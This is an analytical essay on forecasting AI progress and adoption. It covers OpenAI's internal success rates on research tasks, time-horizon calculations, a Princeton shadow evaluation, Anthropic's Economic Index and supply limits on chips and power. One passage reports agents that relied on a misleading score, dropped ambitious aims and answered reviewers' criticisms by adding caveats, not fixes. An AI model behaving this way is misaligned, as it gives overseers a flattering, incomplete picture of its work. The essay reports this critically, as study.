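Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. In 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, they scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task, according to Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten minute AGI*. Models have improved a lot since then, but this gap is still a good reason not to apply a horizon measured on software tasks to other jobs.

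### How OpenAI measured real research tasks

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November.

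For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. Task length is an estimate of how long a human would have taken. Nobody did the tasks by hand to check, and OpenAI doesn't specify how well it assumed that person would know its code. The success rates leave out tasks whose true outcome the classifier couldn't determine. The November report also uses estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and its headline figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

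| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, and they come from work that somebody at OpenAI wanted done, which makes them more relevant to research acceleration than another benchmark record. But the rates behind the averages differ widely between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for three broad categories, and the Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two narrower categories to those in OpenAI's own summary.

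| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

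Agents do worst at serving code, which is a little surprising because a program can usually check whether that code works, while communication is much harder to score. So a clear standard of success doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Serving code may depend on more of the company's existing systems, or researchers may give agents only simple communication tasks. The kinds of work probably also differ in length.

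High-level planning doesn't appear in the table. In September, OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. A success rate for planning would therefore depend on a small and probably unusual sample. OpenAI has much more data on the research work that people delegate than on the work they do themselves, which includes much of the open-ended work.

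### How delegation changes the success rates

OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Take an invented month in which 10% of the tasks are monitoring training runs and 90% are writing serving code. At October's success rates, agents would complete

0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%.

If researchers then learn what agents are good at, and half of the tasks are now monitoring, the overall rate is

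0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%.

That is an increase of 22 percentage points, about as large as the ones OpenAI reported, without any improvement in the agents. The real shift in tasks was probably less extreme. Changes in the tasks can also hide improvement. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer work as the agents improved. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the published rise understates how much the agents improved.

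OpenAI could correct for much of this by applying October's success rates for each kind of work to March's mix of tasks. Better still, it could give a random sample of March's tasks to October's model and have people check the results. An employee with access to the logs could do the first calculation quickly, so private lab data would clearly help here.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes may matter even more. Suppose the classifier can judge only 50 of 100 tasks, and the agents complete 23 of those 50. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. Tasks without a clear outcome are also more likely to be open-ended, so OpenAI's records of real work could have a milder form of the same bias as benchmarks. A forecaster would want to know what share of tasks OpenAI excluded and whether that share is rising.

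A success rate also doesn't show what happens after a failure. If four agents each have a 46% chance of completing a task, and their failures are independent, at least one will succeed 91% of the time. Copies of one model won't fail independently, so the real figure is lower, but running several agents still makes sense when a researcher can quickly see which answer is right. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at peak times in October. On open-ended work, finding the good answer among four plausible ones can take as long as doing the task, and OpenAI's researchers complain that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

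Even so, the researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with the agents are worth at least 100 without them, so each person is at least 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the answer implies a more modest gain than the 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported. The survey also covers only assisted work, so it doesn't show that agents could do research alone.

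### Who had the ideas

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers said that people had come up with every idea they considered central and that AI had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea himself, but it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

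Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring named ideas for both models and credited all of them to people. Several staff said that agents still lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth testing. One pretraining researcher agreed that he was better at this than the agents but had no confidence that his advantage would last.

The change between the two models is the best sign in either report that AI is starting to contribute to open-ended research. But the evidence comes from a few people's recollections, and credit is hard to assign in a long conversation. Someone may remember an agent's one good suggestion and forget fifty bad ones, or come to think of an agent's idea as their own. OpenAI could presumably have staff read a random sample of the conversations, without knowing which ideas had made it into the model, and estimate how often Codex proposes something worth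 testing. That estimate would change a careful outsider's forecast far more than the anecdotes do.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues that data like OpenAI's undermine the case for very short timelines. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart covering only one period, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

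Naam estimates benchmark horizons for comparison using a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's capability index double a model's 80% horizon. His estimates are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Since the real horizons are 16 and 9 minutes, the estimates must be about 528 minutes (8.8 hours) for OpenAI and 369 minutes (6.2 hours) for Google. Because they are projected from another index, an error of five index points would double or halve the gap.

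OpenAI's published success rates are enough for a rough check of the 16 minutes. METR's method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line each time a task doubles in length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)

Here p is the success rate, and a and b are constants. We can represent each time band by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer. The line through October's success rates of 46% and 35% then gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

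The match with Naam's figure is partly luck. He had data on more task lengths, and he raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. The two-band estimate includes no such adjustment. If 10% of requests were bound to fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, the 80% horizon on the remaining requests would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were, it would be 44 minutes. The horizon changes this much because the line is fairly flat, so a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

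The two sides of Naam's comparison may also measure task length differently. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers who already knows the code, a 16-minute task could take a newcomer up to 160 minutes. At that upper limit, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, and the same adjustment would shrink Google's from 41-fold to 4.1-fold. OpenAI could settle this by timing a few newcomers and a few experienced staff on the same sample of tasks.

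Another difference is that METR's models, which also work without help, start with complete instructions, while a researcher at OpenAI may type one vague sentence and expect to clarify it later. A job the agent finishes after one correction is a failure in the November figures, though it may have saved the researcher most of an afternoon. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Agents completed 35% of these tasks without help in October. If over half of the successes still involved an intervention, agents completed over 70% of the tasks in total. If only a third did, the total was about 53%.

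Which rate to use depends on the forecast. The higher rate matters for forecasts of research acceleration over the next year, because a person who corrects an agent twice a day can still get much more done. Jack Clark's forecast allows no human involvement, so the right measure for it is the strict count, which excludes a months-long project if it needed even one correction.

With these adjustments, the gap Naam puts at 33-fold could plausibly be anywhere from about 3-fold to 30-fold. He is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean agents can reliably do several hours of real work. But the 16-minute figure is also misleading, because the agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves.

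### Why the growth rate matters more than the gap

A large gap can close quickly when a quantity doubles at regular intervals. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (log₂ 33 ≈ 5). The horizon on real tasks will therefore reach the current benchmark estimate in about 20 months if it doubles every four months, or about 40 months if it doubles every eight. Google's 41-fold gap adds only about a third of a doubling.

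| Doubling time on real tasks | Time to close a 33-fold gap | Time to close a 3.3-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 40 months | 14 months |
| 19 months | 8 years | 33 months |

The benchmark horizon will keep growing in the meantime. If it and the real horizon both double every four months, the real horizon stays 33 times shorter, a constant lag of 20 months. If the real horizon instead doubles every eight months, the gap grows to almost 190-fold after 20 months. Naam claims that the gap has begun to widen. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict.

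The last row of the table comes from applying the two-band method to March as well as October:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both rows come from the same four percentages, but someone who expects a short timeline could cite the first and someone who expects a long one could cite the second. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the estimated task length at which they are reliable hardly changed. One explanation is that some requests fail regardless of length because they are unclear or a tool breaks. Another is that agents make occasional careless mistakes that better models haven't eliminated. Such mistakes would be a more serious obstacle to full automation.

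The 19-month figure is very sensitive to small changes in the data, because the 16-minute horizon was calculated from two bands of much longer tasks. If October's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes and its doubling time 7 months. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks, which Naam used, give a better answer than this rough method. But his result covers only four months, during which OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

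Clark's forecast runs to the end of 2028, about 25 months after Naam's article. Starting from 16 minutes, OpenAI's 80% horizon would reach about 20 hours by then if it doubled every four months, or about 2.3 hours if it doubled every eight. Both are far short of the months of work that go into a new model. A forecaster who accepts Clark's odds must therefore expect the trend to speed up, think that many short tasks with automatic checks can add up to a long project, or reject the 16-minute starting point.

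Lab staff have an advantage here because they can track the horizon month by month, keep the mix of tasks constant and read the failures. If an insider reported that the 80% horizon on a fixed set of real tasks had doubled every four months for a year, a forecaster with a long timeline should take that seriously.

### Giving agents a whole research project

An 80% horizon measures performance on separate research tasks. In a study published in July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues, in a team led from Princeton, tested whether agents could conduct a whole research project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by members of the team, describes the method, which they call a shadow evaluation. The team asked the researchers behind two AI papers that had not yet been published to write down each paper's main research question. An agent then received the question,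 thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and six days to write its own paper. The answer wasn't online or in the agent's training data, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

The agents handled the engineering, but the original authors clearly rejected both papers. The team spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. Both runs ended hours before the deadline, with less than half of the model-use budget spent.

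These are failures of judgement more than of technical skill, and a benchmark with a clear score would probably have missed most of them. A model can be very good at improving a score and still rely on that score after it has become misleading. But some of the failures look fixable. Better training or instructions could make agents less likely to ignore a time budget or stop early, even without a deeper change in their research ability.

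Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could produce an acceptable paper half the time, they would still fail at both projects 25% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result doesn't show what the best models can do now.

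A frontier lab could run a much better version of this experiment. It has many unpublished research questions, staff who know the answers, and models that outsiders can't use. If it ran 50 projects and reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each paper, it could measure directly how often an agent's research is good enough to use. Neither of OpenAI's reports includes an experiment like this in its main findings. An employee who had seen the results of one would have some of the most valuable private information on whether benchmark success carries over to open-ended work.

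Less ambitious projects show the same division of labour. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes several projects in which scientists used agents to update or speed up their software. People set the goals, the success criteria and the checks, and the agents wrote the code. For example, one researcher wanted GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from short fragments. He first did much of the open-ended work himself by designing a test setup with separate data for training and validation. The model then cut the running time on human data by nearly 15%.

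METR has also been trying to make its tests more realistic. It updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account that relies partly on The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is reportedly doubling every 3.6 months, but no model met METR's standard on work that requires judgement.

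If the working-week figure refers to 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually do, it can be compared with the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data. The gap is then about 18-fold (40 / 2.2), and Naam's is a little less than twice that. The finding on judgement supports his broader point, but it shows only that no model reaches the threshold, not how far below it the models are or how fast they are approaching it. A steady rise towards the threshold would suggest that judgement is following the benchmarks after a delay. Flat scores would be much stronger evidence for a long timeline.

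### Work that labs don't do themselves

AI research is the open-ended work that AI labs can observe best. The researchers, the agents and the results are all in one company, and experiments often show within weeks that an idea is bad. Labs have no comparable record for management, law, medicine or laboratory science.

OpenAI mostly publishes benchmark scores for professional work. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled a rival's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments. The model has to find the relevant facts in source documents and produce work that meets every requirement in a detailed brief. Astra also scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test of long projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. These tasks are much closer to real jobs than coding puzzles are, but someone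 has already decided what the client needs and written down what a good answer contains, which a lawyer often has to work out during the case.

OpenAI could track how agents help its own lawyers and managers, but that would cover only a few departments at one unusual company, and the results would arrive slowly. Nobody knows whether a contract was well drafted until there is a dispute about it, or whether a reorganisation was a good idea until a year or two later. Customers' requests cover a wider range of work but usually omit the outcome, so OpenAI might see a draft diagnosis without learning whether the patient had the disease. In laboratory science, an agent can suggest an experiment in minutes, but someone still has to grow the cells, and an AI lab would need a partner's records to find out whether the suggestion worked.

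Success in AI research should raise forecasts for these fields somewhat, since choosing a good question and noticing a suspicious result are useful in all of them. How much is uncertain, because AI research gives faster and cheaper feedback than most professions. An insider who had watched agents complete months-long research projects on their own would have strong evidence about Clark's successor, but would have to extrapolate from one occupation to every other desk job to forecast the Forecasting Research Institute's much broader AGI milestone.

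## Judging how fast the economy adopts AI

Even a model that could do every desk job would not change the economy until firms used it. Forecasts of growth or employment depend on when models become capable enough, when firms start using them, and when that use raises output. These steps can be years apart, and different people hold the data on each.

Labs know most about what models can do, but they also know a lot about use, because they count the tokens each customer buys and can analyse records of conversations. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that its tool for studying these records covered only what happened inside conversations with Claude, not what people did with the results. A lab might see that an insurer sent it 40,000 claims last month, but it wouldn't know whether the insurer paid its customers sooner, whether clerks checked every answer by hand, or whether the insurer's costs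 fell.

Firms and statistical agencies hold the data on output. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures to look for signs that AI was putting people out of work. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had seen no rise in unemployment relative to less exposed workers. Anthropic's records helped him decide which workers to compare, but the unemployment figures were public.

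### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is the best published example of what a lab can learn about adoption from its own records. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which lets firms build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. Claude then answered set questions about each anonymised transcript, matching it to a work task on a US government list, estimating how long a person would need with and without AI, and judging whether the AI had succeeded.

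Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with a researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and claims only that Claude's ratings are directionally correct. A contract that looks finished can count as a success even if a lawyer later rejects it.

Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks. In the API data, it succeeded at around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chats, where users can correct Claude as they go, the line would cross 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued that far. Claude.ai's success rate was also lower on tasks that require more education, at 70% for requests that need less than a high-school education and 66% for college-level ones.

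Like OpenAI's records of its own researchers, these rates cover only the tasks people chose to give the AI. If customers avoid jobs they expect Claude to fail at, the rates overstate what it could do across the whole economy.

Anthropic also used the index to estimate how quickly use is spreading. Between August and November 2025, Claude use per person grew faster in US states where it had started low. If that continued, use per person would be about equal across the states in two to five years, whereas important 20th-century technologies took about 50 years to spread across the country. The estimate relies on three months of data and measures only how evenly the states use Claude, so it is weaker evidence of fast diffusion than it looks. The states could all converge on a low level of use. Anthropic found no sign that low-use countries were catching up.

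In the newest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to record what each conversation produced, such as a report or an app. It also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users, 86% of whom said AI had made their work faster. The respondents were all regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic acknowledges that "usage data only carries so much information". The report's main text doesn't update the success rates or the productivity forecast from January.

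### How the productivity forecast fell by half

Anthropic had previously estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. The core of the calculation is a sum over tasks:

productivity gain = sum of (task's share of all wages × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

Suppose a task accounts for 1% of wages and Claude makes it ten times as fast. If Claude always succeeds, the task adds 0.01 × ln 10, or about 2.3%, to the total gain. In January, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it, so at a 60% success rate this task would add 1.4%.

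It then allowed for bottlenecks, such as the hours a teacher still has to spend in the classroom even if lesson planning gets faster. The table shows the results in percentage points a year. The last row assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning workers can't easily replace one task with another.

| What the estimate allows for | From chat data | From API data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither failures nor bottlenecks | 1.8 | 1.8 |
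| Failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Over ten years, an extra 1.8 points of growth a year would raise productivity by about 20%, and an extra 0.6 points would raise it by about 6%. The correction for failures may still be too small, because it assumes that a failed attempt neither saves nor wastes time. But the data predate Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, so success rates have probably risen since.

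The choice of which tasks to count adds more uncertainty to the forecast than the correction for failures does. According to a footnote, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, because that threshold reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given a forecast of about 5 points a year. The method credits a task that passes the threshold with its full speed-up across the economy, even if hardly anyone yet uses AI for it, so the threshold is partly an assumption about adoption.

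Anthropic also assumed that firms would take ten years to realise the gain. If they took 20, the 1.0 point a year would fall to 0.5. Forecasters therefore can't use this calculation to estimate how fast firms will adopt AI.

Anthropic's later work is more open about this. Its *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, lets readers set how capable AI will be and, separately, how much people will use it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes three scenarios from the underlying paper. In the mildest, AI can help with a fifth of the economy's tasks but people use it only a fifth of the times they could, or for about 4% of the work, and GDP ends up 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme, GDP ends up 32.4% higher. The economists stress that these aren't forecasts. Although they have some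 of the best usage data in the world, they chose not to predict how much people will use AI in 2030.

### Lab revenue as evidence of use

People who expect fast adoption often point to the labs' sales. OpenAI's finance chief has confirmed that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. The figures for 2026 are less certain. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Audited accounts, which companies must publish when they list their shares, are better evidence than either report.

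Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what customers paid over the past year. If OpenAI's annualised revenue rose smoothly from $20 billion to $70 billion over nine months, the company took in about $30 billion in that time.

Growth like this is good evidence that customers find the models useful, or expect to. It is weaker evidence about how many firms use them, because some tasks need far more tokens than others. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic reports that work conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median one, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. A customer who switches from asking for explanations to asking for apps could buy 15 times as many tokens without anyone new using AI. Tokens also don't measure economic value.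 Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

Revenue can also come from customers who aren't yet making money. A start-up that pays for Claude with its investors' money adds to Anthropic's sales whether or not anyone buys the start-up's product. Large firms may be spending trial budgets they will cut if the results disappoint.

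The two reported revenue figures total $135 billion, which is still only about 0.4% of a US GDP of roughly $31 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. If every dollar spent produced three dollars of extra output, the effect would be a little over 1% of GDP. But if the labs' revenue tripled twice more, it would exceed $1.2 trillion, close to 4% of US GDP. Customers would be unlikely to keep paying that much unless the effects were large enough to show up in national statistics.

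Lab staff see sales figures months before anyone else, but they haven't been good at predicting them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned its capacity for growth of 10 times a year. Revenue therefore roughly tripled in three months, when the plan implied a rise of less than 80%. Growth was faster than planned, so the error doesn't support long timelines, but it suggests that even people with the private sales data couldn't forecast demand one quarter ahead.

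### What firms report

Business surveys include firms that never bought AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a broad sample of businesses whether they use it. About 18% did in November 2025, and 22% in July 2026.

If AI use grows in a straight line, half of US firms would use it by early 2031. If it follows an S-curve, with the odds of use growing by a constant factor, they would reach half in about 40 months, near the end of 2029. Both percentages are rounded, and rounding alone could move the S-curve's date about 9 months earlier or 15 months later. The survey also counts firms equally, so a bank with 100,000 staff counts as much as a café. A firm that uses a chatbot to write job adverts counts as a user even if nothing else about it has changed.

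McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The new users may not have had time to see results, or the agents may not help much. Or competition may have passed the gains to customers, since prices can fall when every firm in an industry cuts its costs. Output can then rise while profits don't. Flat profits are therefore only modest evidence against an effect on the economy.

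Software offers a more direct test, because outsiders can count both the work and the products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so it isn't clear that users wanted the additional software.

This is a much smaller gain than Thomas Kwa's simplest model would predict. Kwa assumed that coding was half of the work at Anthropic, so 2.8 times as much code should produce about 1.67 times as much output. Coding would have to be only about a quarter of the work to match a 30% rise in releases. Kwa was modelling AI researchers, not ordinary software developers, and some of the extra code may have improved existing products without leading to a new release. But the study is a reason to be cautious about assuming that firms outside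 a lab will see the same productivity gains as the lab.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect this sort of gap. They distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of diffusion, in which people and institutions adapt to those products. In their view, diffusion can go only as fast as organisations can change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where dangerous mistakes give organisations good reason to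 be careful.

Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from a lab. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 US firms that use Claude, including law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company. They coded close to 300 uses of AI by how much value the firm reported and how much it had to change to get that value. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines.

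Inc. Russia reports that in 55% of cases, firms said AI had increased the amount or quality of their work. In 19%, it had made no clear difference. Some of these firms had run into a bottleneck elsewhere, and others had spent the time they saved on checking. Interviewees mentioned the volume of AI output to review 49 times, resistance from staff 43 times, the need for expert checks 42 times and regulators only four times. These counts fit Narayanan and Kapoor's point about organisations better than their point about caution in dangerous fields, although firms with the strictest regulators may be less likely to buy Claude.

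One company hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring for a team that processes applications. After the automation, staff needed only two minutes to check a case but kept spending more than ten, so each handled fewer than 6 cases an hour instead of 30. A better model wouldn't have helped much, because the existing one was already good enough.

Everyone interviewed worked at a firm that had chosen Claude and kept it, and Anthropic relied mainly on what people said rather than company accounts. These weaknesses are common in customer research and should make the results look too good. If a fifth of uses have no clear effect even among a frontier lab's customers, the share is probably higher elsewhere.

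Anthropic can observe only its own reorganisation in full. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even in non-technical jobs, employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Some of that waiting is harmless, such as when an employee leaves an agent open over lunch. But if Anthropic's staff struggle to keep up with their agents, a business such as a dental practice is unlikely to find it easier.

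### Whether AI could do the adapting itself

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own adoption, unlike the technologies in their examples, such as the electric motor. It could read a firm's manuals, learn its software, ask colleagues questions and rewrite the procedures that get in its way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected firms to find the models of the time awkward to integrate, but a "drop-in remote worker" would join a company much as a new employee does. He thought such workers might arrive before firms had finished integrating the weaker models, in which case the economic effects would come in a jump.

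The economy might also adopt AI without old firms adapting, if new ones replace them. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian article on the Anthropic interviews, reports that six start-ups built around AI estimated they would need, on average, four times as many people without it. A law firm that could do the work of 100 people with 25 would have a large cost advantage over its rivals.

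Six founders' guesses about an alternative history are weak evidence, and a cost advantage takes time to win customers. If AI-based firms had 1% of a market and the odds of a customer choosing them doubled every year, they would reach half the market in 6.6 years, or in 3.3 years if the odds quadrupled every year. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that new firms still have to get licences, raise money and persuade cautious clients, who themselves work in old organisations. That objection is strongest in medicine and law and weakest in software, where a new firm can reach customers in a day.

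Better models can also make adoption harder for a while. Qubit reports that newer models made many of the firms' purchased AI tools outdated within months. A manager who has just rebuilt a process around one model may not want to do it again a few months later, and one who expects a much better model next year has a reason to wait. If this is common, faster progress in the labs slows adoption at first, as in the earlier forecasting example with a negative correlation.

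### Evidence that would separate the two views

Slow adoption in 2026 does little to settle the argument, because it is about equally likely under both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because organisations are slow to change, and Aschenbrenner expects it because current models aren't yet good enough to work like employees. It would be more useful to know whether organisations need less work to adapt to AI as models improve.

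| Evidence | If organisations set the pace | If AI can do the adapting | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from buying an agent to trusting it with a whole process | Stays long with each new model | Gets shorter with each new model | Customers, and labs in part |
| Staff hired to integrate AI | Rise along with use | Fall while use keeps rising | Firms and job sites |
| Market share of new AI-based firms | Grows slowly outside software | Grows quickly in many industries | Tax and business statistics |
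| Software releases and downloads | Keep lagging behind coding activity | Start to catch up | Anyone who counts them |

On hiring, the evidence so far slightly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Ten of the 58 firms told Anthropic they had hired more people because of AI, mostly for implementation and IT support. But about two-thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and only two said that AI had eliminated a role and that someone had lost a job as a result. A forecaster who watches for layoffs could therefore miss the change for some time, because the lost jobs are ones that firms never advertised. McCrory's unemployment figures are limited for the same reason, since they compare exposed workers with other workers and don't count the jobs that exposed workers might have had.

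A lab could run the test in the table's first row mostly from its own records. For each quarter's new customers, it could measure how many months passed before they let agents finish a given type of task without asking for approval. If that time fell from a year to three months over several model releases, at hospitals and insurers as well as software companies, people who expect diffusion to take decades should shorten their forecasts. A lab employee who had seen such figures would know something important that the public doesn't. The figures would still leave out firms that had decided not to buy, so the employee would need to check them against the Census survey.

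## Judging the limits of chips, power and construction

Even firms that have reorganised around AI can use only as much of it as the labs have chips to run. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Labs also need these chips to train better models. Lab staff know when their own chips should arrive, but manufacturers and grid operators know much more about how many chips the whole industry will be able to run in 2029.

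### From a silicon wafer to a working cluster

Factories make the circuits of AI processors on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. These factories take years to build and equip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the best processors. Other manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. Server makers mount these units in racks, and technicians wire the racks into a cluster. The building that houses the cluster needs cooling, transformers and either a grid connection or its own power station.

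The waits for chips, power and construction differ by years. The chairman of SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that new wafer capacity takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). The waits below for turbines, transformers and finished memory are International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. The construction range comes from Epoch AI, as cited in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and the power-line range comes from a 2025 IEA report.

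| Step | Typical lead time | Who knows most |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity for memory wafers | 4 to 5 years or more | Memory makers |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | Memory makers; buyers know their own orders |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | Turbine makers |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Manufacturers and utilities |
| New transmission lines | 4 to 8 years in advanced economies | Utilities and grid operators |
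| A very large data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Builders, permit offices, Epoch AI |

Developers do many of these things at once, so the opening date depends on whichever finishes last:

opening date = latest of (chips arrive, building ready, power available)

Suppose a data centre's chips will arrive in 12 months, its building will be ready in 20, and the utility can supply power in 36. If the chips arrive six months early, the data centre still opens in 36 months. If the developer finds a way to get power in 18 months, the data centre opens in 20. Inside information about chip deliveries is therefore little help in predicting the opening date when power is the last thing to arrive.

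Paying more can get a buyer a turbine sooner. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so its owner would pay a lot to avoid one. But unless the manufacturer expands production, another buyer then has to wait longer.

### Memory until 2030
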